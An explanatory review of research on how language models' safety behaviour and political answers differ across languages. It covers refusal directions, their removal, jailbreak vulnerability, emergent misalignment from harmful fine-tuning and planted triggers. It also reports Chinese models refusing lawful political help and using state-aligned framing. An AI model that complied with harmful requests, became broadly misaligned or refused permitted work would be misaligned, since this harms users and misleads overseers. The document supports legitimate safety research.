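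With the target-language examples, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half of the gap to high-resource languages. In Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, so the signal was too weak or ambiguous to read. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the remaining failures, but the model answered even after the program added the direction, so a better threshold could not fix them.

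The researchers report that the repair did not reduce the models' general abilities, citing nearly unchanged accuracy on a knowledge test. But the models scored only 23% to 35% before the repair, and guessing among the four options would score 25%, so most of the scores had little room to fall.

Retraining can reduce the failures further. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on safety data in several languages, limiting the changes to the outputs of the shared neurons. The rate of harmful answers in Bengali fell from 65.7% to 11.4%. An earlier training method without this limit reduced it to 12.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from multilingual safety training rather than from the choice of neurons. Such training could improve how well the model recognizes harmful requests, how reliably it refuses the ones it recognizes, or both, so the result doesn't show which of the two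 had failed.

### Evidence against a universal signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Aziz and colleagues. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in four small models, with translations that native speakers had corrected. For each language, they took the difference r between the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts, without rescaling it, and calculated how much of the English difference it retained:

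retained share = (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

If unsafe and safe prompts are 10 units apart in English and 0.5 units apart along the same direction in Hausa, the retained share is 5%. Almost all the shares were below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

A signal can be readable even when the share is small. If scores vary by only 0.1 units within each group, a distance of 0.5 separates the groups perfectly. But a negative share means that unsafe prompts score lower than safe ones on average, which is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. For Amharic in Llama, Oppong and colleagues found a share of −7.4%, while Aziz and colleagues could separate the two kinds of prompt far better than chance. The teams used different prompts and layers (16 and 10), and Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten languages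 instead of English alone. Any of these differences might explain the conflict.

Oppong and colleagues also rewrote the translated prompts to fit local culture. The differences r for the literal and rewritten versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. This evidence is weak because they compared both versions with the same safe prompts, which alone makes the two differences more similar. The study is also correlational, and the researchers note that splitting Amharic words into many tokens may have distorted their measurements.

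Native speakers who read the answers found examples that fit different explanations. Mistral gave a fluent Swahili answer to a harmful request, which suggests it understood the request but did not refuse. In other cases, models repeated the prompt, switched languages or produced corrupted Amharic script, so they may not have understood the request.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with after Ivanova removed a direction computed from each language.

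| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English direction controls refusal in all four languages, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably affect refusal in any language. The second conclusion is a little too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of the remaining refusals in Belarusian.

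The asymmetry may reflect how researchers compute the direction more than how the model refuses. If a model answers 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir, the average activations for those requests contain little information about refusing. The choice of layer may also matter. All the comparisons used layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. Ivanova tested only one model and could check the Bashkir translations only partially.

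Models may also fail for different reasons in different languages. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested three small models on translated prompts in 18 languages. For each language, they trained a separate classifier to detect harm from the models' activations. In languages with at least a moderate amount of text, such as Hindi and Turkish, the classifiers' AUROC was 85 or higher, even where models often complied with harmful requests. Ifebi and colleagues attribute these failures to a harm signal that stays below the refusal threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUROC approached chance in the late layers, so the signal seems to have been lost.

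Swahili again fits no simple pattern. Ifebi and colleagues found that the main refusal direction barely separated harmful from harmless Swahili prompts in all three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. But Oppong and colleagues found, also in a Llama model, that transfer from English was strongest in Swahili. Results for a single language and model can evidently depend on the prompts and the method.

### What does a readable signal prove?

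A classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests may be detecting their topics. Wang and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions, and Aziz and colleagues extended the same dataset. A direction that distinguishes requests about crime from requests about cooking would classify such prompts well without representing harm.

Ifebi and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure and length, and they could still read the signal in most languages. But the paired prompts contain different words, so a classifier could rely on dangerous vocabulary. Harmless requests that use the same vocabulary, such as how to treat a poisoning, would be a harder test.

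The language of the classifier's training data also matters. A classifier trained on Hindi examples can pick up any pattern that separates them, including patterns the model never uses. Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from languages other than Swahili, so its success in Swahili is better evidence that the model represents something shared across languages.

Even a shared signal may not affect the model's behaviour in Swahili. Adding the harmfulness direction can't establish whether it does, because the addition can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The restored refusals show that the model can still refuse in Swahili, but not that it had recognised the harm. In the repair, the outside classifier chose which requests got the addition. A more direct test would compare Swahili requests with each other. If the model refuses those with higher scores more often, even among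 requests on similar topics, it probably uses the signal.

A model can also recognize harm partially. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests fall by the same amount, the model distinguishes them as well as before, and only the threshold is wrong. If the scores of harmful requests fall more than those of harmless ones, recognition has weakened too. Ifebi and colleagues found both a weaker harm signal and a weaker refusal signal in most of the failures they classified. They found no case in which the model had a strong harm signal but suppressed the refusal. The evidence therefore supports a weakened harm signal that fails to trigger refusal better than full recognition without refusal.

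Similar measures can also give different impressions of the same activations. Ivanova used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap, and found 0.356 for English and 0.046 for Bashkir. But this score depends on distances in all directions, most of which have nothing to do with harm, so two groups can overlap by this measure and still be easy to tell apart along a single direction. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues describe the separation outside English as weak, while Aziz and colleagues find harm easy to detect.

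Some failures may reflect a poor grasp of the language rather than a safety problem. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals had nothing to do with harm. A model that understands little Amharic would behave this way. Its answers may also be too poor to help anyone, so failing to refuse a harmful request does not always produce a harmful answer. In Belarusian, Ivanova's model complied with about 25% of the harmful requests, but only 16% counted as successful attacks.

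### Which explanation fits which languages?

| Model and languages | Main evidence | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, low-resource languages | Recalibration restores many refusals, and the classifier misses most of the remaining harmful requests | Weak action for some requests, weak recognition for the rest |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low-resource languages | Harm is readable, but the model often answers even after the direction is stronger | Action, with poor comprehension a possible cause in Amharic |
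| Llama 3.1 8B, low-resource languages | Recalibration works only with examples from the target language | Action, with scores on a different scale |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Japanese and Korean | Harmful and harmless requests are clearly separated, but the model answers 25% to 29% of the harmful ones | Action |
| Llama, Qwen and Aya models, Yoruba and Zulu | Harm is barely readable in late layers | Recognition, although Aziz and colleagues could read it in Yoruba at earlier layers |
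| Qwen2.5-14B, Bashkir and Tajik | Adding the English direction cuts compliance to just over 40% | Unclear, because the signal may be at another layer |

Both explanations allow a language-specific failure to involve a shared mechanism. The model answers most harmful requests in Bashkir and few in English, but removing the English direction also removes most of its refusals in Bashkir. The languages differ in how strongly a request activates the shared mechanism. These experiments give little reason to expect separate safety rules for Bashkir.

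The shared mechanism does not explain why the signal is weaker in some languages. The model may have seen too little text in a language to understand the requests, or too few refusals in that language during post-training. Japanese and Korean suggest that the second cause can matter by itself, since Llama separates harmful from harmless requests well in both. To distinguish the two causes, researchers would have to train models while separately varying the amount of ordinary text and the number of refusal examples.

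## Does training in one language change behaviour in all of them?

Researchers can test whether behaviour transfers between languages the same way they test whether facts do, by training a model in one language and questioning it in others. If they train it only on English examples and its Hindi answers change too, the change must have reached Hindi through something the two languages share. They cannot establish this just by finding that a finished model's answers match in both languages.

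A single training step shows how this can happen. In much of each layer, the model multiplies activations by a matrix of weights. Training on an English example with activations x_E changes those weights by −η g x_Eᵀ, where g is the gradient (it points towards a larger error) and η sets the size of the step. For a prompt in another language with activations x_L, the layer's output then changes by:

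−η g (x_E · x_L)

The output change in language L, as a fraction of the change for the English example, is (x_E · x_L) / (x_E · x_E). If the activations are (3, 4) in English, (4, 2) in Hindi and (1, −0.5) in Yoruba, the Hindi output changes by 80% as much as the English output (20/25) and the Yoruba output by 4% as much (1/25). If x_E · x_L were negative, the output in language L would move in the opposite direction from the English output.

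Real training combines many such steps across many layers, so this formula can't predict a model's answers. But it suggests that partial transfer should be common. It also shows that the shared part need not be a concept such as harm. For example, a chat model receives the same special tokens at the start of its answer in every language, and a change tied to those tokens could affect all languages.

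### Harmful training in English

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow harmful training. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless data. The paper counts misbehaviour as emergent misalignment only if both the prompt and the content of the misbehaviour fall outside the subject of the training.

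A model trained on insecure code could learn only to write insecure code, or it could become harmful more generally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. The same may be true of languages if becoming harmful in all of them takes a simpler change than becoming harmful in English alone.

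In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 study from a research programme run by the AI company Cohere, Joana da Matta and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that supports more than 70 languages, on harmful English text. They then tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. They also found evidence of a shared misalignment direction in the model's activations, and transfer was strongest in the languages whose activations overlapped most with it. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) says, a little more cautiously, that such directions "may generalize between languages".

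The link between overlap and transfer fits the formula above, but it is only a correlation. A model has to write coherently to give a recognisably malicious answer, so weak Yoruba could lower both the overlap and the measured misalignment. Removing the English direction while the model answers in Yoruba would be a better test. Tiny Aya may also be an unusually favourable case for transfer, because another project in the same programme found that most of the model's features are shared across languages.

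The assistant's persona may explain some of the unevenness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) traces emergent misalignment to features for the character a model adopts. If English training changes that character, the change should carry over less well to languages that represent the assistant differently. Yoo and colleagues found something similar when they pushed Qwen3-32B away from its assistant persona, which made it more vulnerable to persona-based jailbreaks. The push had a larger effect along the direction for the language in use than along the English one.

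Other researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on openly harmful data in one language makes it less safe in many languages. Some studies have tested planted triggers, which set off unwanted behaviour when they appear in a prompt, but their results conflict on how well that behaviour transfers between languages.

### Harmless training can change refusals too

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the examples have nothing to do with safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, studied this in nine languages. They generated 1,000 harmless English instructions with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each language separately, using three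 random seeds. They evaluated 357 models in total, including variations in the training settings.

Each model received 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in its training language. The table shows how often three of the smallest models complied.

| Model and training language | English requests, before → after | Requests in the training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, English | 30.2% → 65.5% | |
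| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 34.5% → 38.4% | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, English | 83.2% → 69.8% | |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

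Training on harmless Hindi text made Gemma and Llama comply with far more harmful requests in English, so the change crossed languages. In Llama, the same training lowered compliance with harmful requests in Hindi. A single shared safety setting could not produce this result, because it would move compliance in both languages the same way. But with gentler training, Llama's compliance rose in both languages, to 43.0% in English and 25.3% in Hindi, so the result depends on the strength of the training.

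The largest relative increase was in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in Portuguese. Its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages, so a developer who tested only in English would probably have missed the problem.

Such ratios can exaggerate the difference between languages, because most models start from a lower compliance rate outside English. Training in Portuguese multiplied Gemma 3 1B's compliance rate by 3.4 in Portuguese and by 2.4 in English, but the rate rose by about 42 percentage points in both languages.

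A fall in compliance with harmful requests does not always mean that a model has become safer. Qwen3 0.6B also complied with fewer harmless requests after training, so it had probably become worse at answering requests of any kind. The Irish results are hard to interpret because native speakers judged 17% of the Irish training examples they checked to be inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

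Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far training moved the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, but often changed those models' compliance rates the least. The smallest movements coincided with the largest increases in compliance in the Llama models, but with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B.

The researchers suggest that a small disturbance leaves a model uncertain, and that some models then tend to comply while others tend to refuse. The evidence for this is thin because each comparison covers only nine training languages, and the English-trained models are outliers that may account for much of the pattern. The measurement also used only English prompts, so it can't show why Llama's compliance fell in Hindi.

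### Can safety training in English protect other languages?

Training a model in English can make it produce less toxic text in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models to prefer the non-toxic continuation in about 25,000 English pairs, each with one toxic and one non-toxic option. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B. The researchers attribute the smaller improvement in larger models to a training method that adjusted less than 2% of the weights.

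Li and colleagues explain the transfer by how the MLP in each layer builds its output:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ = σ(kⱼ · x)

Each neuron j has a key kⱼ, which responds to a pattern in the activations x, and a value vⱼ, which makes certain words more likely. The function σ turns the match between the key and the activations into aⱼ, which measures how active the neuron is. The researchers found neurons whose keys responded to toxic prompts, and whose values promoted toxic words, in many languages. After the English training, these neurons were much less active in the other languages too.

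In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues could estimate how well the training would transfer to a language from how reliably the model matched sentences in that language with their English translations. This again links the size of the effect to overlap with English.

Refusals are less predictable. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026), English safety training sometimes failed to help in Italian and made some models worse, even though Italian is well represented. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) studied refusal training in 12 European languages. Neuwinger and colleagues cite their work as evidence that English-only training transfers unevenly.

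*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared training on English refusals with training on the same refusals in several languages. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across languages on two test sets, AdvBench-x and MultiJail.

| Model | Before training | English only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% / 10.9% | 42.9% / 23.5% | 0.3% / 1.6% |
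| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% / 19.9% | 12.2% / 21.7% | 1.1% / 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% / 31.5% | 7.2% / 11.0% | 0.2% / 2.2% |

English training removed most of Llama's harmful answers, barely changed Qwen and made Gemma much worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what a model learns about safety in English can stay confined to English. That fits Qwen but doesn't explain Gemma, because the training made Gemma worse in other languages too. The harmless fine-tuning experiments suggest that almost any further training can disturb existing refusals, which may explain Gemma's result. The multilingual set contains several translations of each English example, so some of its advantage may come from more training.

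### From many languages to a new one

Safety training transfers more reliably when it covers several languages. When Zhang and colleagues left only Bengali out of Llama's safety training, the rate of harmful answers in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one test set and from 73% to 15% on the other.

Neuwinger and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. They trained models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, then tested them on harmful requests in those languages and 16 others.

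| Model | Trained languages, before → after | Other languages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The model also improved in the other 16 languages, which would not have happened if it had learned refusals separately for each language. English-only training probably had a different result because a model can reduce its errors on English examples by changing parts that only English uses. With dozens of languages, changing the parts they share reduces the errors on all of them at once. However, some of the 16 languages may be closely related to trained ones, which would make transfer easier.

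The side effects differed between languages even though the training covered all of them. In languages other than English, Olmo refused an average of 2.7% of harmless requests before the training and 19.8% after it, while in English the rate stayed at about 10%. One explanation is that Olmo gave few harmful answers in English before the training, so it needed little correction there, while the training pushed it too far towards refusal in the other languages.

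### Safety neurons that languages share

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the neurons that transfer safety from one language to another. For each language, they selected the neurons in the attention part of the model that mattered most for harmful requests, leaving out those that mattered equally for ordinary requests. They called a neuron shared if they selected it for both English and another language. Harmful answers tended to be less common in languages with more shared neurons.

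Switching off the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers outside English by 9 to 12 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by about 6 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off random neurons changed it by less than 1.5 points, so the shared neurons help cause refusals. They probably don't account for all of the effect, because switching off all the safety neurons of each language, shared or not, raised the rate by 26 to 37 points. The effect of the shared neurons alone is at most about a third of that, although Zhang and colleagues call the two effects comparable. The comparison is only approximate, because the averages cover slightly different languages and the shared neurons are a smaller group.

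The earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues on the same two models found a much larger role for the shared neurons, with increases of 45 to 53 points. They selected neurons by a different method and counted only those that appeared in every language they compared. Estimates of how much of a model's safety is shared evidently depend on how researchers define a safety neuron.

Training results are also weak evidence for any particular set of neurons. Zhang and colleagues achieved the multilingual results in the table by adjusting only English safety neurons. When they adjusted the same number of random neurons instead, Llama's rate on AdvBench-x still fell from 30.2% to 5.2%, which is 83% of the improvement from adjusting the safety neurons. In Qwen, adjusting random neurons produced 42% of the improvement on AdvBench-x and only 4% on MultiJail. The choice of neurons clearly helped, but most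 of Llama's improvement came from the multilingual examples.

Single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) follows safety signals through several layers and finds that languages share a small subset of the pathways. Sharing also varies with depth. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), safety features were almost entirely separate in the early layers and overlapped most in the middle ones, and English diverged from the other languages again near the output. In the late layers, English and any other language had at most 3.3% of their combined safety features in common in Llama, and at most 12.5% in Qwen. If training in English mainly changes these late features, the model can learn to refuse in English without refusing more in Bengali.

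### Uneven effects from the same internal change

Training can change a model's internals equally in two languages but change its behaviour more in one of them. Suppose a model refuses every request with a harm score above 5, and English training lowers the scores of all harmful requests by 1 in both English and Portuguese. If 5% of harmful requests score between 5 and 6 in English and 30% do in Portuguese, compliance rises by 5 percentage points in English and 30 in Portuguese, because more Portuguese requests were close to the threshold. To distinguish this from weak transfer, researchers would have to measure the scores before and after training.

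A threshold can explain why one language changes more than another, but not why Llama's compliance rose in English and fell in Hindi. Either some part of the model affects the two languages differently, or Llama became worse at answering in Hindi. Misalignment transferred to seven other languages and refusals to 16, which conflicts with the idea that each language has its own safety mechanism. The training experiments therefore fit the work on refusal directions, which suggested a shared mechanism that different languages activate to different degrees, but they also suggest that some parts are specific to each language.

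Changes in behaviour also seem to transfer between languages more easily than edits to single facts, which often fail to carry over between scripts. This may be because a model uses the same few steps to refuse thousands of harmful requests, while each fact has its own subject and answer. An error in a refusal mechanism is therefore more likely to appear in many languages than an error in one stored fact.

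Most of these experiments measure transfer in only one direction. Da Matta and colleagues trained in English and tested in other languages, while the main experiments by Hawkins and colleagues tested each model only in English and its training language. Neither design shows whether Hindi training affects Urdu more than English training does. A fuller experiment would train a separate copy of the same model in each language and test every copy in all of them, with harmless training of the same length as a control. If Hindi and Urdu affected each other more than either affected English, the shared part would be common to a group of related languages rather than to all languages.

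## When is the text written in a language the cause of the answers given in it?

Behaviour a model learns in one language often carries over to others, yet many political answers change with the language of the question. One explanation is a corpus effect, in which the model repeats what people have written in that language. The other is developer policy, in which the developer trains the model to avoid a subject or take a certain position on it, or filters out some answers. Either could explain why a model developed in China might praise China's government when asked in Chinese.

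### From state media to a model's answers

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most complete attempt to trace political answers to training text. It combines six studies, most of them about China.

The researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of multilingual training text, for state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. They identified matches by comparing five-word sequences. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, making such text about 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

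Commercial developers may have filtered this material out of their training data. To check, the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed 3% to 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages. The phrases were therefore probably in the training data, though this doesn't show how much they affected the models' answers.

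To measure the effect, the researchers continued pretraining an open model, Llama 2 13B, on state-coordinated documents. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, against about 50% expected if the documents had no effect. The original model had called China an autocratic country. The retrained model denied this and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy, according to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

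This is the only one of the six studies that changed the suspected cause, so it is the best evidence that such text can shift a model's answers. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary training, because recently added documents influence a model more, as the researchers point out. Llama 2's original training text also contained very little Chinese, which probably increased the new documents' influence.

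The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. In a blind test, nine annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Questions from real users produced the same pattern, as did questions about Russia and North Korea.

The last study covered 37 countries, each with a language spoken mainly there. In countries with less media freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English, but there was little difference in countries with freer media. The researchers repeated this test with GPT-5.5 for 38 countries and found the same relationship.

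No single study establishes that state media caused the difference in commercial models, as the researchers acknowledge. Countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their languages have online. Censorship also removes criticism, so a model could become more favourable to the state without being trained on any state media. The training text would still be the cause, but filtering out the state's own articles would not fix the problem. A more decisive experiment would be to train two models from scratch, one with state-coordinated text and one without, and compare their answers in both languages.

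### How much text comes from state media?

State media make up a larger share of the text elsewhere than in China. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large training corpora for pages from state media websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They classified the outlets as controlled, such as Russia's RT, or independent, such as the BBC. The last column below is the product of the first two.

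| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

A high share of text from controlled outlets doesn't mean that one government dominates. These outlets include the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, so some of the text may oppose the government of the country where most speakers of the language live.

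State media supplied only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora. Li and colleagues also counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues searched for matching phrases, which also finds copies elsewhere. A news page from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) describes how state phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary text. Blocking a list of state websites would therefore remove only part of that phrasing.

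In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Most of the recent change came from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages for training.

State media can also affect an answer without being in the training text. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. A chatbot that searches the web in the language of the question could therefore give different answers in different languages even if its training text had no effect. Researchers testing the effect of training text need to turn web search off.

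### A worldwide pattern without a known source

Differences between languages also appear on subjects that concern many countries at once. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. There were ten pro-Russian statements, each paired with a pro-Ukrainian one on the same topic. Each model rated every statement ten times in 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 responses. The balance for a language is:

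balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The score can range from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian). The average over the three models was negative in every language, from −70.5 in Ukrainian to −27.3 in Sango, which is spoken in the Central African Republic. It was −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin.

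Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared the results with political data:

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable public opinion of Russia | 35 | 0.57 |
| Lack of support for Ukraine in UN votes | 183 | 0.38 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.71 |

Answers in a language thus tend to match the politics of the countries that use it. Chupilkin did not trace any wartime propaganda into the training text but suggests that some may have entered it. The same correlations would appear if models had learned from ordinary people's opinions, since Swedish speakers probably write more in support of Ukraine than Mandarin speakers do.

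A model's weak language skills could also explain part of the pattern. If a model understands a language poorly and rates every statement closer to the middle of the scale, the balance moves towards zero, which in this test looks like a shift towards Russia. The Central African Republic had the most Russia-leaning balance of any country, at −38.3. If that is the average of French and Sango, its two official languages, French must be at about −49, close to the average country. The country's position would then depend entirely on Sango, a language with very little text online. Weak language skills can't explain everything, because Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia were among the most pro-Ukrainian countries, although their languages have far less text than Russian. Some statements may also be stronger in one language than in another, because software produced and checked the translations.

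The models leaned the same way in all 112 languages and differed only in how far. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a similar pattern when testing political ideology in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass. But when prompted for left-libertarian answers, the models gave answers closer to that position than to the authoritarian right in every language. The paper suggests that models use a broadly shared representation of ideologies across languages, and that translation and the text in each language shift the results. Political answers that vary by language may therefore come from language-specific influences on that shared representation, much as refusals seem to.

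### Comparisons that separate text from policy

Most studies change either the language, the model or the subject of the question. Each comparison rules out some explanations and leaves others open.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| One model, the same question in two languages | Text in each language | Post-training or filters that differ by language |
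| One language, models from different countries | Developer policy | Different pretraining text |
| One model and language, with only the country in the question changed | Special treatment of that country | Slanted text about that country |
| Identical refusals to unrelated questions | A filter outside the model | Rarely anything else |
| Two models, trained with and without the text | The text | Other effects of removing so many documents |

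In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied both the language and the model. They tested seven Chinese models, one French model and one American model, all able to interpret images. The models described politically sensitive pictures or, in one condition, introduced a person or event given only the name. A judge model then checked each answer for state-aligned framing, which advances the Chinese government's account, such as by calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a "vocational training centre".

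| Models | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Two other models | 1.6% | 6.4% |

All nine models used state-aligned framing more often in Chinese. Chinese regulation is unlikely to explain the increase in the French and American models, so text written in Chinese is the better explanation. The measured rates of this framing are probably too low, because the judge missed more than half of the cases that human experts identified.

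The researchers estimated the two influences together with this model:

log odds of state-aligned framing = α + γ × (Chinese prompt) + δ × (Chinese developer) + effect of the task

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The estimate of γ means that a Chinese prompt multiplies the odds by 3.67, which would raise a probability of 5% to about 16%. The formula assumes that the language has the same effect on all models, whoever developed them, and the researchers found that this assumption fits their data.

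If Chinese developers had trained their models to take the official line mainly with Chinese-speaking users, the prompt language should have a larger effect in their models than in others. By the rates in the table, a Chinese prompt multiplied the odds by about 3.0 in the Chinese models and 4.2 in the others. In percentage points, however, the increase was larger in the Chinese models, at 11.6 compared with 4.8. Two models from outside China are too few to establish whether the language effect is independent of the developer.

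The Chinese models also used state-aligned framing more often than the other models did in the same language. The gap was 12.5 percentage points for the most sensitive images and 3.2 for milder ones. Yang and colleagues argue that differences in training text alone would not easily explain why the gap was larger for the most sensitive images. But state media differ from other sources mainly on sensitive subjects, so a model trained on more of their text could show the same pattern. The difference between the two groups of models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

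Refusals depend more clearly on the developer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models 145 political questions in Chinese and English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese models and others. Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the questions and Western models at most 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Chinese developers have a clear reason for this, because they must register AI services with the authorities before launch, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not show that regulation caused the refusals.

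### Changing only the country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, kept the request the same and changed only the names of the cities and the government. All the requests concerned lawful, non-violent politics. When the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 was asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, it gave a practical plan. When the request named Chinese cities, the model directed the user to official channels. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused in English.

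| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Neither general caution about politics nor a failure to understand the requests can explain such large differences between otherwise identical requests. In a separate test in Chinese, three of the Chinese models correctly recognised 95.2% of political criticism as not calling for collective action, although Chinese models often refused to help write such criticism.

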